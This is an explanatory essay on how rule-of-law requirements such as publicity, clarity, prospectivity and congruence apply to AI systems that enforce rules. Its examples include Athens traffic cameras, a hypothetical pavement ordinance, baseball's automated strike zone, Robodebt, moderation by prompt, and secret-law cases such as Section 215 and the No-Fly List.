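# Rule-of-law requirements for AI systems that enforce rules on people

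## What the rule of law asks of an enforcer

The rule of law is the ideal that people who hold power over others should use it under settled, public rules and not as they please. Philosophers and lawyers developed it with kings, judges and officials in mind, but governments and companies now give some of the work of enforcing rules to software. In Athens, a roadside camera photographed a man scratching his ear at the wheel, and its AI system classified the gesture as a phone call. He received a notice of an offence that carries a €350 fine and 30 days without a licence. He avoided both penalties only because he denied the offence and asked the police for the picture, according to *Kamery z AI kontrolują ruch drogowy. Mandat za... drapanie po uchu*, an article on the Polish news portal Interia.

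An AI enforcer is an AI system, together with the body that runs it, that detects breaches of a rule and sanctions or blocks people, or decides that someone else should do so. The definition includes the body because only people can publish a rule, change it or correct a mistake. The Athens camera system is an AI enforcer because it picks out who gets a notice, even though police officers can cancel the notices. Software that only maps accident blackspots for a traffic department is not an AI enforcer. The ear-scratcher's case was one of many mistakes. The same cameras reported a suitcase as a passenger without a seat belt, and LiFO's *«Έξυπνες κάμερες»* (2026), a Greek news report from June, put the number of mistaken phone tickets at 1,300, with another 3,800 speeding tickets rejected.

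### Fuller's eight requirements

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, drew up the best-known list of what the rule of law demands in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He reached it through a story about a king called Rex, who comes to the throne eager to reform the law and fails in eight different ways. Each failure yields a requirement, and Smuha (2024), in *The Rule of Law*, restates all eight briefly:

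1. Generality: there must be rules. Rex cannot draft a code, so he settles disputes one by one, and nobody can find a pattern in his decisions.
2. Publicity: people must be able to find out the rules. Rex writes a code and keeps it secret.
3. Prospectivity: a rule must exist before the conduct it applies to. Rex offers to settle each year's disputes when the year is over, with the benefit of hindsight.
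4. Clarity: people must be able to tell what a rule forbids. Rex publishes a code that not even lawyers can follow.
5. Consistency: the rules must not contradict each other. In the next version, every provision collides with another.
6. Possibility: people must be able to comply. Rex gives subjects whom he summons ten seconds to appear.
7. Stability: the rules must not change too often. Rex amends the code faster than anyone can learn it.
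8. Congruence: what officials do must match the rules they have declared. Rex finally has a good code, takes the bench himself, and hands down judgments that bear no relation to it.

Publicity, prospectivity, clarity and congruence matter most for AI enforcers, because an operator can drop all four and still have a system that runs perfectly well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) explains why this is possible. Citizens learn from a law what they must do, and officials learn from it what to do when citizens don't. A secret or retroactive law is useless to citizens but can still work well enough as an instruction to officials. A program that takes the officials' place needs no published text or readable wording, so the declared rule (the text that people are told they must follow) can differ from the operative rule (whatever in fact decides the outcome) without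 the system breaking down.

The remaining four requirements raise fewer new problems. Generality is easy to achieve when one model scores everyone. Constant amendment is a problem mostly because it deprives people of advance notice, and checking the rules for clarity also reveals contradictions. If a rule demands the impossible, the fault is in the rule, whoever enforces it.

The Athens driver's case is about congruence. He had little to complain about on the other three counts, because he could have looked up the ban on phones at the wheel before he set out, and he would have understood it.

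### Planning and restraint

These requirements matter partly because they help people plan. People who know the rules, and can count on officials to follow them, can arrange a life or a business around them. The economist Friedrich Hayek wanted government "bound by rules fixed and announced before-hand" for this reason. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, tied predictability to human dignity, because governing predictably means treating people as capable of planning their own future. A shopkeeper who sells through an online marketplace also needs predictable rules, so that she knows which goods would get her account closed before she orders the stock.

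The rule of law also requires restraint of arbitrary power. Gowder (2016), in *The rule of law*, describes the danger as an open-ended threat. An official who can harm people more or less at whim can make them live in fear and extort deference from them. Vague laws give officials this power because officials can manipulate the wording to punish whomever they want. Retroactive laws do too, because officials can aim such a law at someone who has already opposed them.

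This danger remains when enforcement is automated. A classifier scores a minister's car by the same procedure as anyone else's, which takes some discretion away from the officer at the roadside. But that discretion passes to whoever configures the system, who has more of it than the officer did. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) gives the example of COMPAS, a secret commercial algorithm that informs decisions in the United States on whether to detain defendants before trial. The head of the company that owns COMPAS could sway these decisions across many jurisdictions by telling the engineers to prefer a different measure of fairness. Previously, an individual would have had to go through legislatures or courts to have that much influence.

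Helping people plan and restraining the enforcer sometimes require different disclosures. A driver can plan without knowing the camera's threshold, the score at or above which the system acts, because they only need to leave their phone alone. But someone outside the operation must be able to check the threshold, because an operator that can secretly lower it can issue as many fines as it needs to meet its budget.

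### What passing the tests proves

Raz also argued that meeting these requirements does not make a system good. He compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which makes the knife good at cutting whatever its owner wants to cut. Suppose a government announces a year ahead, in plain words, that members of a hated minority may not use the railways, and then installs face-recognition gates that apply the ban without error. The system would be wicked even though it is public, prospective, clear and congruent.

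For someone who has to judge an actual system, the narrow reading of the rule of law, which does not require the rules to be just, is the more useful one. An auditor can find out whether fines match the published rule without first settling whether the rule is just, and opponents can then criticize the rule itself. Some writers resist separating the rule of law from justice. Fuller thought that open legality and cruelty were hard to combine, since even the most perverted regimes hesitate to write their cruelties into law. That may hold as a tendency, but apartheid South Africa put many of its cruelties into statute. The British judge Tom Bingham refused to call persecution the rule of law, however scrupulously officials followed the statute. Against this view, Raz argues that if the rule of law means the rule of good law, then explaining it takes "a complete social philosophy", and the term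 no longer has a useful function of its own.

An AI enforcer that meets the four requirements may still be illegitimate, because they cover only how power is used. Lazar separates that question from what the power is for and who gave its holders the right to it. He still considers how power is used necessary to legitimacy, arguing that people who cannot find out how they are governed are not governed legitimately. However, he allows exceptions for extremely valuable goals and treats legitimacy as a matter of degree.

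### Sanctions and blocks

The Athens notice was a sanction that reached the driver after the act. Other AI enforcers make the act impossible. An upload filter blocks a video before it appears, a chatbot refuses a request, and a drone's software will not start the motors next to an airfield.

Roger Brownsword, a British legal scholar, calls this kind of regulation by design "technological management", and in *Technological management and the rule of law* he asks whether the spirit of Fuller's principles applies to it. One could argue that it doesn't, because a block, unlike a rule, doesn't depend on obedience. A rule leaves people able to do what it forbids, so they must know the rule to obey it. The drone stays on the ground whether or not its owner has read the aviation rules, so publishing them would add nothing to the owner's compliance.

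The argument is right about obedience, but people also need rules so that they can plan and contest mistakes. A block on drones near an airfield enforces somebody's decision about where they should not fly, even if nobody has written it down. A surveyor who has accepted a job next to the airfield needs to know those limits before the day of the job. People must also be able to contest a block, because blocks make mistakes, as cameras do. A filter against pirated music can block a lawful quotation, and the uploader will struggle to show the mistake without a written rule to point to. In one respect a block is harder on people than a fine. A driver who thinks the police have misread the law can do the thing anyway, refuse to pay the fine and argue the point before a judge, but someone stopped by a filter has done nothing that a court could rule on and may never get a hearing.

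Part of the argument still holds. People need less precision in advance about blocks than about prohibitions, because misjudging the edge of a block usually loses them a few minutes, while misjudging the edge of a prohibition may lose them money or a licence. The case for restraining operators is as strong as before, and perhaps stronger, since an operator who quietly widens a block can remove an option from millions of people who may never notice that they had it. If the operator also counts refused attempts towards closing an account, the block has become part of a sanction, and users need the full protection of the rule. Brownsword describes the rule of law as a compact between regulators and the people they regulate, and asks what conditions beyond Fuller's a moral community might want to add to it for technological management.

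### Companies as enforcers

*Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (2019) proposes a map of regulation that separates rules from technology and public regulators from private ones. Upload filters and chatbot refusals mostly fall on the private side. It is not clear that Fuller's requirements apply there, because he was writing about law and a platform's content policy isn't law.

Gowder holds that the rule of law regulates states, and that other principles govern private coercion. A state claims a monopoly on legitimate force, tells people they are obliged to submit, and leaves them nobody to turn to. A mugger makes no such claims, and the victim can at least call the police. On this view, a company that bans a user unfairly may well do wrong, but it does not violate the rule of law. Gowder makes an exception for private power that resembles the state's, above all in how hard it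 is to resist. His example is the rich of classical Athens, who could overwhelm an ordinary citizen one on one.

Another defence of companies rests on contract. The user accepted terms that allow the company to delete posts and close accounts, and anyone who dislikes the terms can leave, so the company owes only the procedure it promised. Lazar answers that consent to online terms is close to worthless as things stand, and that better consent forms would not fix this. A company can use the data one person agrees to share to draw inferences about other people who agreed to nothing. Consent also has moral force only when people can reasonably refuse, and he thinks opting out of digital life is too burdensome for that. He says he is sceptical but does not claim to have settled the question.

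Lazar's point about leaving is the strongest of these, but it applies less where people have few alternatives. A trader whose customers all come through one marketplace cannot leave as easily as a member of a hobby forum or many users of competing chatbots. Even under the contract argument, publicity and congruence still apply, because nobody can agree to terms that the company keeps to itself, and a company that enforces something other than its terms breaks its own agreement. Clarity and prospectivity are less secure, because a user can agree to a clause that lets the company remove whatever it finds objectionable and rewrite the terms when it likes.

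Lazar defines governing by what an organization does, whether it is a state or a company. He says that to govern is to "settle on, implement, and enforce the norms" by which an institution functions. A social media company does this when its policy staff decide what counts as harassment, its engineers build that decision into a classifier, and the system deletes posts. An AI provider does it by deciding which requests its model will refuse. Lazar's example is GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model. Its refusals could come from the underlying model, later training or a separate moderation layer, and it was unclear how they corresponded to the company's vague terms of service.

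Companies also govern on behalf of states. Many governments exempt platforms from liability for pirated material if they remove it promptly, so platforms have built filters. Because their main incentive is to limit costs and legal exposure, the platforms remove too much. If rule-of-law requirements bound only public bodies, a government could avoid them by handing enforcement to a company.

Meeting the requirements would not settle whether a company should have this power. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, makes this point about Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions. The board can make moderation less arbitrary, but it cannot explain why Meta should set the terms of so much public speech when no public authorised it to do so.

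Taken alone, Lazar's definition would also cover a volunteer who runs a moderation bot on a hobby forum. He therefore makes the demands of the rule of law rise with the stakes, and they should also rise as it becomes harder for people to leave. A provider whose chatbot refuses to write a rude limerick owes the user little beyond publishing a usage policy and following it. If a benefits office uses the same model in its claims portal, and a refusal there ends the claim, the office and the provider jointly owe the claimant everything a human official would.

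## Find the rule the system actually applies

Nobody can check whether a rule is public, clear or faithfully enforced without knowing what the rule is. The declared rule is easy to find in a statute book or on a terms-of-service page. The operative rule, which the system actually applies, is harder to find, and an assessor has to piece it together. Its parts may be spread across a memo, a folder of labelled photographs, a model file and one line of a settings file, and often no single person in the organization knows them all.

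### From ordinance to fine

In a hypothetical city, the council passes an ordinance that "no business shall unreasonably obstruct the pavement". The council does not define "unreasonably", so the streets department issues a guideline telling staff to count an object as an unreasonable obstruction if it covers more than 40% of the pavement's width. Contractors sort photographs of shopfronts into breaches and non-breaches. A supplier trains a model on the sorted photographs to score new ones between 0 and 1. The city issues a fine when the score is 0.80 or above.

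| Layer | Choice in the invented city | Who makes it | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | Ban on "unreasonable" obstruction | Elected council | Published ordinance, minutes of the debate |
| Internal guideline | More than 40% of the width | Streets department officials | Memo, perhaps with legal advice |
| Labelled examples (or a prompt) | Which photographs count as breaches | Contractors | Labels and labelling instructions |
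| Model | Training method and version | Supplier's engineers | Version number, training and test logs |
| Threshold | 0.80 | A manager or an engineer | A setting, often without reasons |
| Action | Fine, warning or inspector's visit | Department managers | Case log, notice to the business |

The score reflects how strongly a photograph resembles the ones that the contractors marked as breaches, not how much of the pavement an object covers. A flower stand that covers 45% of the width might score 0.70 in poor light and pass, while one that covers 35% might score 0.85 because of its shadow. The outcome depends on whether this version of the model gives the photograph a score of 0.80 or more, and a shopkeeper would not find that rule in the ordinance or even in the guideline.

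Every layer can change who is fined. A stand that covers 35% of the width but blocks a wheelchair ramp arguably breaches the ordinance, yet the guideline allows it. Thresholds have the same effect in real systems. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) notes that many red-light cameras allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds after the light changes. A driver who crosses on red within that period is not fined. The action layer also raises questions, such as whether a stand left out all week incurs one fine or seven.

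### Gaps that people choose

Some of these gaps are accidental, and others are deliberate. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) traces how Major League Baseball automated the strike zone, the imaginary box over home plate that a pitch must cross to count as a strike when the batter does not swing. Although the rulebook defines the box precisely, the league took seven years to settle on a version for its cameras, and that version differs from the rulebook's. In the rulebook, the top edge is midway between the batter's shoulders and the top of his trousers as he prepares to swing, and the bottom edge is just below his kneecap. The automated system sets the edges at 53.5% and 27% of his standing height. The rulebook's box also has depth, while the system uses a flat plane above the middle of the plate.

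League staff had a separate reason for each change. They gave up on measuring the batter's stance because the tracking data were unreliable and the system had no measurement point between the hip and the shoulder. Fans wanted more action, so staff tried several percentages in the hope of reducing strikeouts and walks, and settled on a pair that slightly reduced strikeouts. They flattened the box and moved it back because of curveballs. A curveball that clips the rulebook's box is officially a strike, but umpires rarely call it one and warned the league that nobody would believe a system that did.

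Wang and colleagues argue that people should treat the enforcement technology as the rule itself rather than an approximation of it. They are right if the goal is to predict the next call, but an assessor also needs the written rule as a benchmark, to check whether whoever departed from it had the authority to do so. The league writes the rulebook and runs the cameras, so it can change either to match the other. A streets department has no power to amend an ordinance, and it should not be able to do so by choosing a number.

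### Rules written as code

Hand-written code looks like the easy case, because anyone who can read the program can read the rule. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues presented an experiment on this, "Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?". They asked 52 programmers, each working alone, to automate the enforcement of speed limits and apply it to the same hour-long commute, according to *Strict-ish liability*, a post on the Oxford University blog Practical Ethics. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), everyone received speeds from a Toyota Prius's on-board computer and the matching speed limits. One group was told to implement "the letter of the law". Other students also received a written specification,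 reviewed by a computer scientist and an attorney, and some of them heard it explained aloud.

The number of tickets for the same drive ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Suppose the sensor takes a reading each second and the driver is slightly over the limit for a minute. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 60 tickets. A program that treats the whole minute as one offence issues a single ticket, and one that allows the 5 to 10 miles per hour of leeway that police officers usually give issues none. Traffic law did not settle which program was correct, because its drafters did not have continuous automated enforcement in mind. Even a careful driver could be ticketed, because the car crept over the limit on hills when its cruise control was set exactly to the limit.

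The researchers then asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that all but one said no, and that she would agree if she could build in an exception for herself. The researchers warned governments against outsourcing such coding, because even details that look minor need to be decided by someone with rule-making authority. They also wanted the code to be open to examination.

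The participants were students without legal training, and professionals who shared one specification would probably differ less. The experiment also dates from when people wrote such programs by hand. A language model can now write one in seconds, but whoever asks for it must still specify what counts as a single offence, or accept whatever definition the model uses.

Better drafting helps only up to a point. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) examines an article of EU road transport law that legislators meant for digital tachographs, the devices that record when drivers drive and rest. Even terms that the regulation defines, such as driving time, cause problems when a programmer has to compute them, and such problems have already led to court cases in Spain, France and Germany. Legislators could remove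 the ambiguity for programmers by writing the law in a formal language, but most of the people bound by the law could not read it.

Lawyers could in principle check the code against the statute. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language for turning statutes into code, and its developers asked French lawyers whether they could certify that a program did exactly what the law says "and nothing more". Many said they could not. The law came from the US tax code, and the developers suspected that the lawyers did not know it well enough. If so, a city needs a reviewer who knows its own ordinance, even if the program is easy to read.

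### Robodebt

Code can also follow an unlawful guideline perfectly. In 2015 the Australian government introduced a scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare. The Department of Human Services designed it to reach back to the 2010–11 financial year, and it relied heavily on income averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator.

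Australian benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered whole years. The department's software spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The software averages her earnings to A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 each fortnight while on benefits, and the department demands money she does not owe.

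Robodebt's fault lay in the rule it applied, which replaced what a person actually earned in a fortnight with what they would have earned if their pay had never varied. The system needed no machine learning to do this, and its arithmetic could be correct. In the preface that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, Catherine Holmes, who led the later inquiry, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" for deciding entitlement to benefits.

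The Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Tribunals struck down the use of averaging in numerous decisions, but the department kept using it (Community Legal Centres Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*). The New Daily (2023) reported evidence that officials ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income, and late that year the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful.

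By then the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business. The New Daily reports that the government collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. In 2020 the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, began in August 2022 and heard 115 witnesses, including mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Its July 2023 report described Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and a sealed chapter recommended referring several people for prosecution, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). The approval of another class action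 settlement in June 2026 brought the cost to the government above A$2.4 billion, SBS News reported in *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

An auditor who compared the debts with the department's own method could have found every one of them correct. The mistake shows up only when someone compares the method with the law, so having an official check each calculation before the letter went out would not have helped. An assessor should therefore compare every layer with the legal text, not just with the layer directly above it.

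### Trained classifiers and prompts

Anyone who obtained Robodebt's method could state it in a sentence, but nobody writes down the rule that a trained classifier applies. As Denvir, Fletcher and colleagues explain in *The Devil in the Detail*, programmers put the rules into older systems at the start, whereas machine learning infers them by relating the outcomes of past cases to their facts. The rule therefore depends on whoever decided those cases. If the invented city trained its model on old fines from inspectors who overlooked café tables but fined fruit stalls of the same size, the model would learn to treat the two differently, even though the guideline makes no such distinction.

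An operator can also give its policy to a language model in ordinary words. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) call this method "policy-as-prompt" in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, takes a written policy and returns a label and an explanation for each post. The method is attractive because a platform can change its rule by editing a sentence, without training anything, and because the prompt is a record that people can read.

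However, the prompt is only part of the rule the system applies. Models give the developer's instructions priority over those of the business that builds on the model, and the business's instructions priority over the user's. Neumann and colleagues point out that an operator who seems to be writing firm rules is only adding an instruction to this hierarchy, and it may conflict with the instructions above it. The same prompt can also produce different decisions when the supplier replaces one version of the model with another.

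If the invented city gives a language model only the ordinance, the model has to interpret "unreasonably" itself, so it applies its own guideline, which no official has approved. If the city adds the 40% guideline, the model must still estimate widths from a photograph, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how close the case was.

Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist human moderators. They base this on earlier research, not an experiment of their own. A platform that handles millions of posts a day cannot have a person decide each one. Operators can more easily follow their advice to test how decisions change when the wording of the prompt or another layer of the stack is altered.

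### Questions for an assessor

The same questions work for all three kinds of system, although the documents that answer them differ.

1. Which legal text or policy authorizes the sanction, and which of its words did someone have to interpret?
2. Who turned those words into something a system can measure, and did anyone with authority over the rule approve the result?
3. What exactly did the programmers, labellers or model receive? For a language model, this means the complete prompt, including any instructions that the supplier adds.
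4. Which version of the code or model was running on the day of the decision?
5. What is the threshold, who set it, and why did they choose that number?
6. What happens between the score and the sanction? Exemptions, human checks and the way the system counts repeated detections all belong here.
7. Do the answers predict what happened in real cases?

The last question is a check on the others. The assessor takes a sample of old cases from the log, works out from the documents what should have happened, and compares this with what did. If a bakery should have been fined according to the documents but never was, the description of the system is missing a layer. Perhaps someone keeps a list of exempt businesses, or an inspector quietly cancels fines on market days. This check tests whether the description is complete, which is different from measuring how often the fines were wrong.

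### When a model has no statable rule

Sometimes even complete answers do not reveal a rule that anyone could write down. Lazar traces the opacity of AI systems to secrecy, complexity and inscrutability. An operator can end secrecy by disclosing what it knows and reduce complexity by documenting each part. Inscrutability remains because a model may weigh billions of relations among its variables, and its output can jump or reverse direction unexpectedly. For example, the score for a flower stand might rise as the stand gets wider, then fall as it gets wider still.

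An assessor can still map how such a model behaves. In the invented city, they could edit one photograph so that the stand covers 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50% of the width, and note where the score passes 0.80. They would repeat this in rain, at night, and with café chairs in place of flowers. They might learn that fines usually start at about 45%, but at 35% for dark objects. If a language model attributes a fine to the width of the stand, the assessor can test that explanation by narrowing the stand in the photograph and checking whether the decision changes.

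Denvir and colleagues describe a more ambitious method, reverse-engineering rules from a trained model and moving them into an ordinary rule-based system. The extracted rules are a useful summary, but they are not the rules actually applied as long as the original model makes the decisions. If they match the model in 95 cases out of 100, the other five people receive a false explanation of why they have to pay. The city could avoid this by using the extracted rules to make the decisions, if they are lawful and accurate enough.

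Often the best remedy is to use the model for less. The city could use it only to estimate how much of the pavement an object covers, and have ordinary code compare the estimate with 40%. The model would still get some widths wrong, but the city could once again say what rule it applies, and a shopkeeper could dispute a fine by measuring the pavement and the object.

Some judgements, such as whether a post is harassment, cannot be reduced to one measurement. The operator can then use the score to select posts for a person, who applies the written policy and gives their own reasons. This takes time and money, and is not worth it for every system. A spam filter can use a score that nobody can explain, because its mistakes do little harm and the recipient can check the junk folder. An operator that wants to fine people or close their accounts based on such a score has no rule to show them, and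 should not automate the decision until it does.

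## Decide what must be public

An assessor who has pieced together an operative rule will have drawn on many documents and settings, and the operator will rarely want to publish them all. In the invented city, only the ordinance is public so far. American national security scholars have studied a similar problem, because their government has often run programmes under public statutes and unpublished rules.

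### What counts as secret law

Dakota Rudesill, an American law professor, defines secret law as legal authorities that require compliance but are "classified or otherwise withheld from the public", according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In *Secret Law*, Manes (2018) counts an internal document as law, whatever its title, if it lays down generally applicable rules or principles that the relevant officials regard as binding. A memo that tells all subordinates how to handle a type of case is law, but an order to carry out one operation is not. Manes calls such law secret if the government has not officially released it to the public, even if Congress and the courts have seen it.

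These documents instruct officials, not the public, and Manes grants that calling them law may sound odd, but he wants to know which rules the government follows in dealings that affect the public. That is the right focus for AI enforcers too. The streets department addressed its memo to its own staff, yet the memo helps determine which shopkeepers pay. A leaked rule is still secret on this definition, which makes sense because an operator can disown a leaked handbook or replace it without telling anyone.

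Rules can also be hard to find without being secret. *Secret Law Revisited* (Nelson, 2019) distinguishes obscure law from secret law, and the two call for different remedies. A platform should summarize a ban that is buried on the fortieth page of its terms, but it has to publish one that it keeps in an internal handbook.

Secret interpretations of public texts are the hardest kind of secret law to notice, because people who look up the law find the published text and have no reason to keep looking.

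### Section 215

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, a 2001 counterterrorism law, let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to order companies to hand over business records and other "tangible things" that were relevant to an authorized investigation. An ordinary reader would assume that investigators had to show some link between the records and the case. From 2006, the court secretly accepted a much broader reading. Goitein (2016) explains in *The New Era of Secret Law* that this reading allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect vast amounts of irrelevant records, as long as officials thought relevant ones were among them. The NSA used it to collect records of essentially all domestic phone calls.

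The text was public all along, and people debated it openly. Congress had to decide in 2010 and again in 2011 whether to renew the provision, and civil liberties groups lobbied hard for changes. They worried mostly about library records, because they feared the FBI would target people for what they read or said. Manes concludes that years of lobbying were almost completely irrelevant.

Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, exposed the programme in 2013. Computer scientists soon showed that analysts could probably look through the calling histories of millions of Americans, although the agency had tagged only a few thousand numbers as suspicious. A federal appeals court ruled that the programme was illegal, and Congress narrowed the law in 2015.

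The invented city reads "unreasonable" as "more than 40% of the width", which is far more modest than the court's reading of "relevant" and easier to defend. But a shopkeepers' association that wanted a different limit would, like the civil liberties groups, campaign over the wording of the ordinance even though the 40% limit was in a memo.

### Three harms

Manes argues that secret law harms individual liberty, democratic accountability and the separation of powers. It harms liberty because people who can't find out what the law forbids give up lawful activities to avoid breaking it. They also can't say which rule an official has broken, so they lose the means to object. A driver at a traffic stop, by contrast, can in principle find out what the officer may demand.

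His main example is the American terrorist watch lists. A Stanford graduate student ended up on the No-Fly List, which bars people from commercial flights in US airspace, because an FBI agent misunderstood a form. The government fought her in court, and the mistake came to light only at trial, eight years after she had sued.

Section 215 illustrates the harm to democracy. Manes adds that secrecy makes laws worse as well as less democratic, because experts outside the government cannot point out their flaws. If the streets department had published its AI enforcer's 40% limit, a wheelchair user might have told the department that the limit ignores ramps.

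Secrecy weakens the separation of powers by making it harder for Congress and the courts to check the executive. Members of Congress had to go to a secure facility to read classified material, often without expert staff, and could not discuss it in public. Jim Sensenbrenner, one of the PATRIOT Act's original sponsors, later said he would have voted against renewal in 2011 had he known how officials were applying section 215. A few senators did know, but they could warn their colleagues only through vague hypotheticals. Lawyers, journalists and human rights researchers challenged foreign surveillance in court, but the Supreme Court dismissed their case in 2013 because they could not prove that the government had intercepted their communications.

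A company has no legislature to keep uninformed, so this part of the argument needs some adjustment for private enforcers. They still answer to courts and regulators, which depend on people being able to say what happened to them. A seller who has lost her marketplace account will struggle to argue that the company broke its contract if she doesn't know which rule its system applied.

### Publicity and the right to rule

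Some philosophers think secrecy is wrong even when it causes none of these harms, as a defender of a particular secret rule might claim. Christopher Kutz, whom Manes quotes, holds that secret law undermines a government's right to rule, because a claim to rule rests on law as a distinctive way of governing, "with aspirations beyond mere thuggish control". It is strange for a government to tell people they ought to obey a rule it refuses to show them.

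Lazar reaches a similar conclusion by comparing public authority to consent. Consent makes permissible something that would otherwise be wrong, such as driving off in someone else's car. It is doubtful whether consent counts if the person giving it did not know what they were agreeing to. Other people must also be able to find out about it, or the neighbours will reasonably try to stop the driver. And people need to know what they have agreed to in order to withdraw their consent. He thinks all this applies when a community authorizes someone to govern it.

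Lazar illustrates the point with a town that deputizes 100 litter constables. A computer system picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day, a constable orders a passer-by to pick up litter that she didn't drop. He cannot prove his appointment, so she has no more reason to obey him than to obey any other stranger. Lazar concludes that the town's attempt to give the constables authority failed because it was made in secret.

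The example shows that people must be able to check who has authority, but not that they must be able to read the rules, since a constable with a badge and a secret rulebook would pass the same test. Lazar supports public rules with a second argument, about how authority is used. Legitimate power has limits, and people can't hold an official to those limits if they can't tell whether the official is respecting them. A city must therefore publish both its decision to use cameras against obstructions and an account of what the cameras enforce.

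His standard is that a reasonably competent citizen should be able to determine that the power is legitimate. This does not require a technical explanation of the model. In most cases the operator can meet the standard by explaining the system as a whole, without explaining each decision separately.

### Doubts about publicity

In *Logically Private Laws*, Duncan MacIntosh (2018) argues that certain good laws can survive and work only if the public doesn't know about them. If they were public, some would be easy to evade, and voters would get rid of others that they disliked for bad reasons. He reports that Canada's party leaders have long had a little-known pact to keep the death penalty off the parliamentary agenda, because they believe public anger after a horrible crime does not reflect what Canadians really want.

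MacIntosh has two replies to the complaint that secret laws give no fair warning. The first is that some laws are meant to authorize officials to stop people who would act regardless, not to deter anyone, and a warning would only help those people succeed. The second is that hardly anyone knows the law anyway. MacIntosh says he could not recite a single one of his country's laws, yet he obeys them. He doesn't know the exact rule on jaywalking, but he knows not to walk recklessly into traffic. He argues that people work out what the law is by asking what it ought to be, so a good secret law should not come as a moral surprise.

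This is a fair description of the laws against theft and murder, and of part of what AI enforcers do. People don't need to read a platform's policy to know that it may remove death threats. But many rules settle questions that morality leaves open. A shopkeeper, for example, couldn't work out the 40% figure by thinking about what she owes to pedestrians.

Machine learning creates a further difficulty for MacIntosh's argument. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, he suggests that people can follow rules they have never read because they tend to extend examples in the same way. A classifier may not extend them in the way people do. If the city's model is stricter with dark objects than with pale ones, a sensible person can't reliably predict what the system will do from their idea of what the law ought to be.

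The point about stopping people is stronger, especially for systems that block an act without punishing it. But outsiders cannot detect mistakes if they don't know the rule. MacIntosh would rely on elected representatives to oversee secret laws without telling the public, and on choosing officials of good character. Judges and members of Congress oversaw the Section 215 programme, yet it changed only after a leak.

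Theorists usually take publicity to mean either that people must know the law or that they must be able to look it up. In *Publicity and the Rule of Law* (2021), Brian Kogelmann rejects both accounts and proposes that officials should hold people accountable for breaking a law only if those people were aware that it regulated their conduct. Under this principle, the city would have no right to fine a florist who had never heard of its guideline, even if the guideline was posted online.

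Courts would find that principle hard to apply, and it could reward people for staying ignorant. An AI enforcer could apply it more easily by sending a warning the first time it detects a breach and a fine only after the second. This is a good idea for minor offences, but it can't replace publication, because voters and journalists don't learn about the rule from a private warning.

### Three airport cases

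Travellers have challenged unpublished rules in court, with mixed results. On 4 July 2002 John Gilmore, a Californian, tried to fly from Oakland to the Washington area and refused to show identification. Staff at one airline gave him conflicting accounts of whether the requirement was a government law or an airline policy. At San Francisco airport, where he tried another airline, a sign required passengers to present identification. A security employee said that the policy came from government directives that changed as often as weekly and that he could not show Gilmore.

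In *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (2006), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected Gilmore's claim that an identification policy he could not read violated his right to due process. The judges read the policy in private and found its standards clear. They held that Gilmore had received adequate notice because staff had told him about the policy and how to comply. They distinguished his case from an earlier one about a vague criminal statute because the identification policy carried no criminal penalty and only kept people off planes.

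The facts of the case give some reason to doubt that a summary is enough. The directive gave passengers a choice of showing identification or undergoing a more thorough search. The sign mentioned only identification, and a ticket agent told Gilmore that he could not avoid showing it, although other employees told him about the search. Passengers could not check these statements against the directive's text, as the judges could. The *Gilmore petition*, which asked the Supreme Court to take the case, stressed that the government had acknowledged both the directive and its purported contents and still refused to release it. The court's point about penalties would also excuse most AI enforcers, since a company that bans a user imposes no criminal penalty.

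In Latif v. Holder, thirteen people, four of them veterans of the US armed forces, could not board flights and believed they were on the No-Fly List. One of them, Ayman Latif, was stuck in Egypt with his family and lost his monthly disability benefit of $899 because he could not return for medical evaluations. The government said it listed people on "reasonable suspicion" of links to terrorism, but it withheld its detailed guidance and the specific criteria for the No-Fly List. Anyone who complained received a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the list.

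In *Latif et al v. United States Department of Justice et al* (2014), Judge Anna Brown of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon found that the complaints procedure for the No-Fly List fell far short of due process, because the plaintiffs had received neither reasons nor evidence. Since officials needed only reasonable suspicion to list someone, she thought simple factual errors with easy explanations would likely go uncorrected. The ruling did not establish a general right to read the criteria for listing. Manes reports that the government later described the general criteria, after years of litigation, but kept the details secret.

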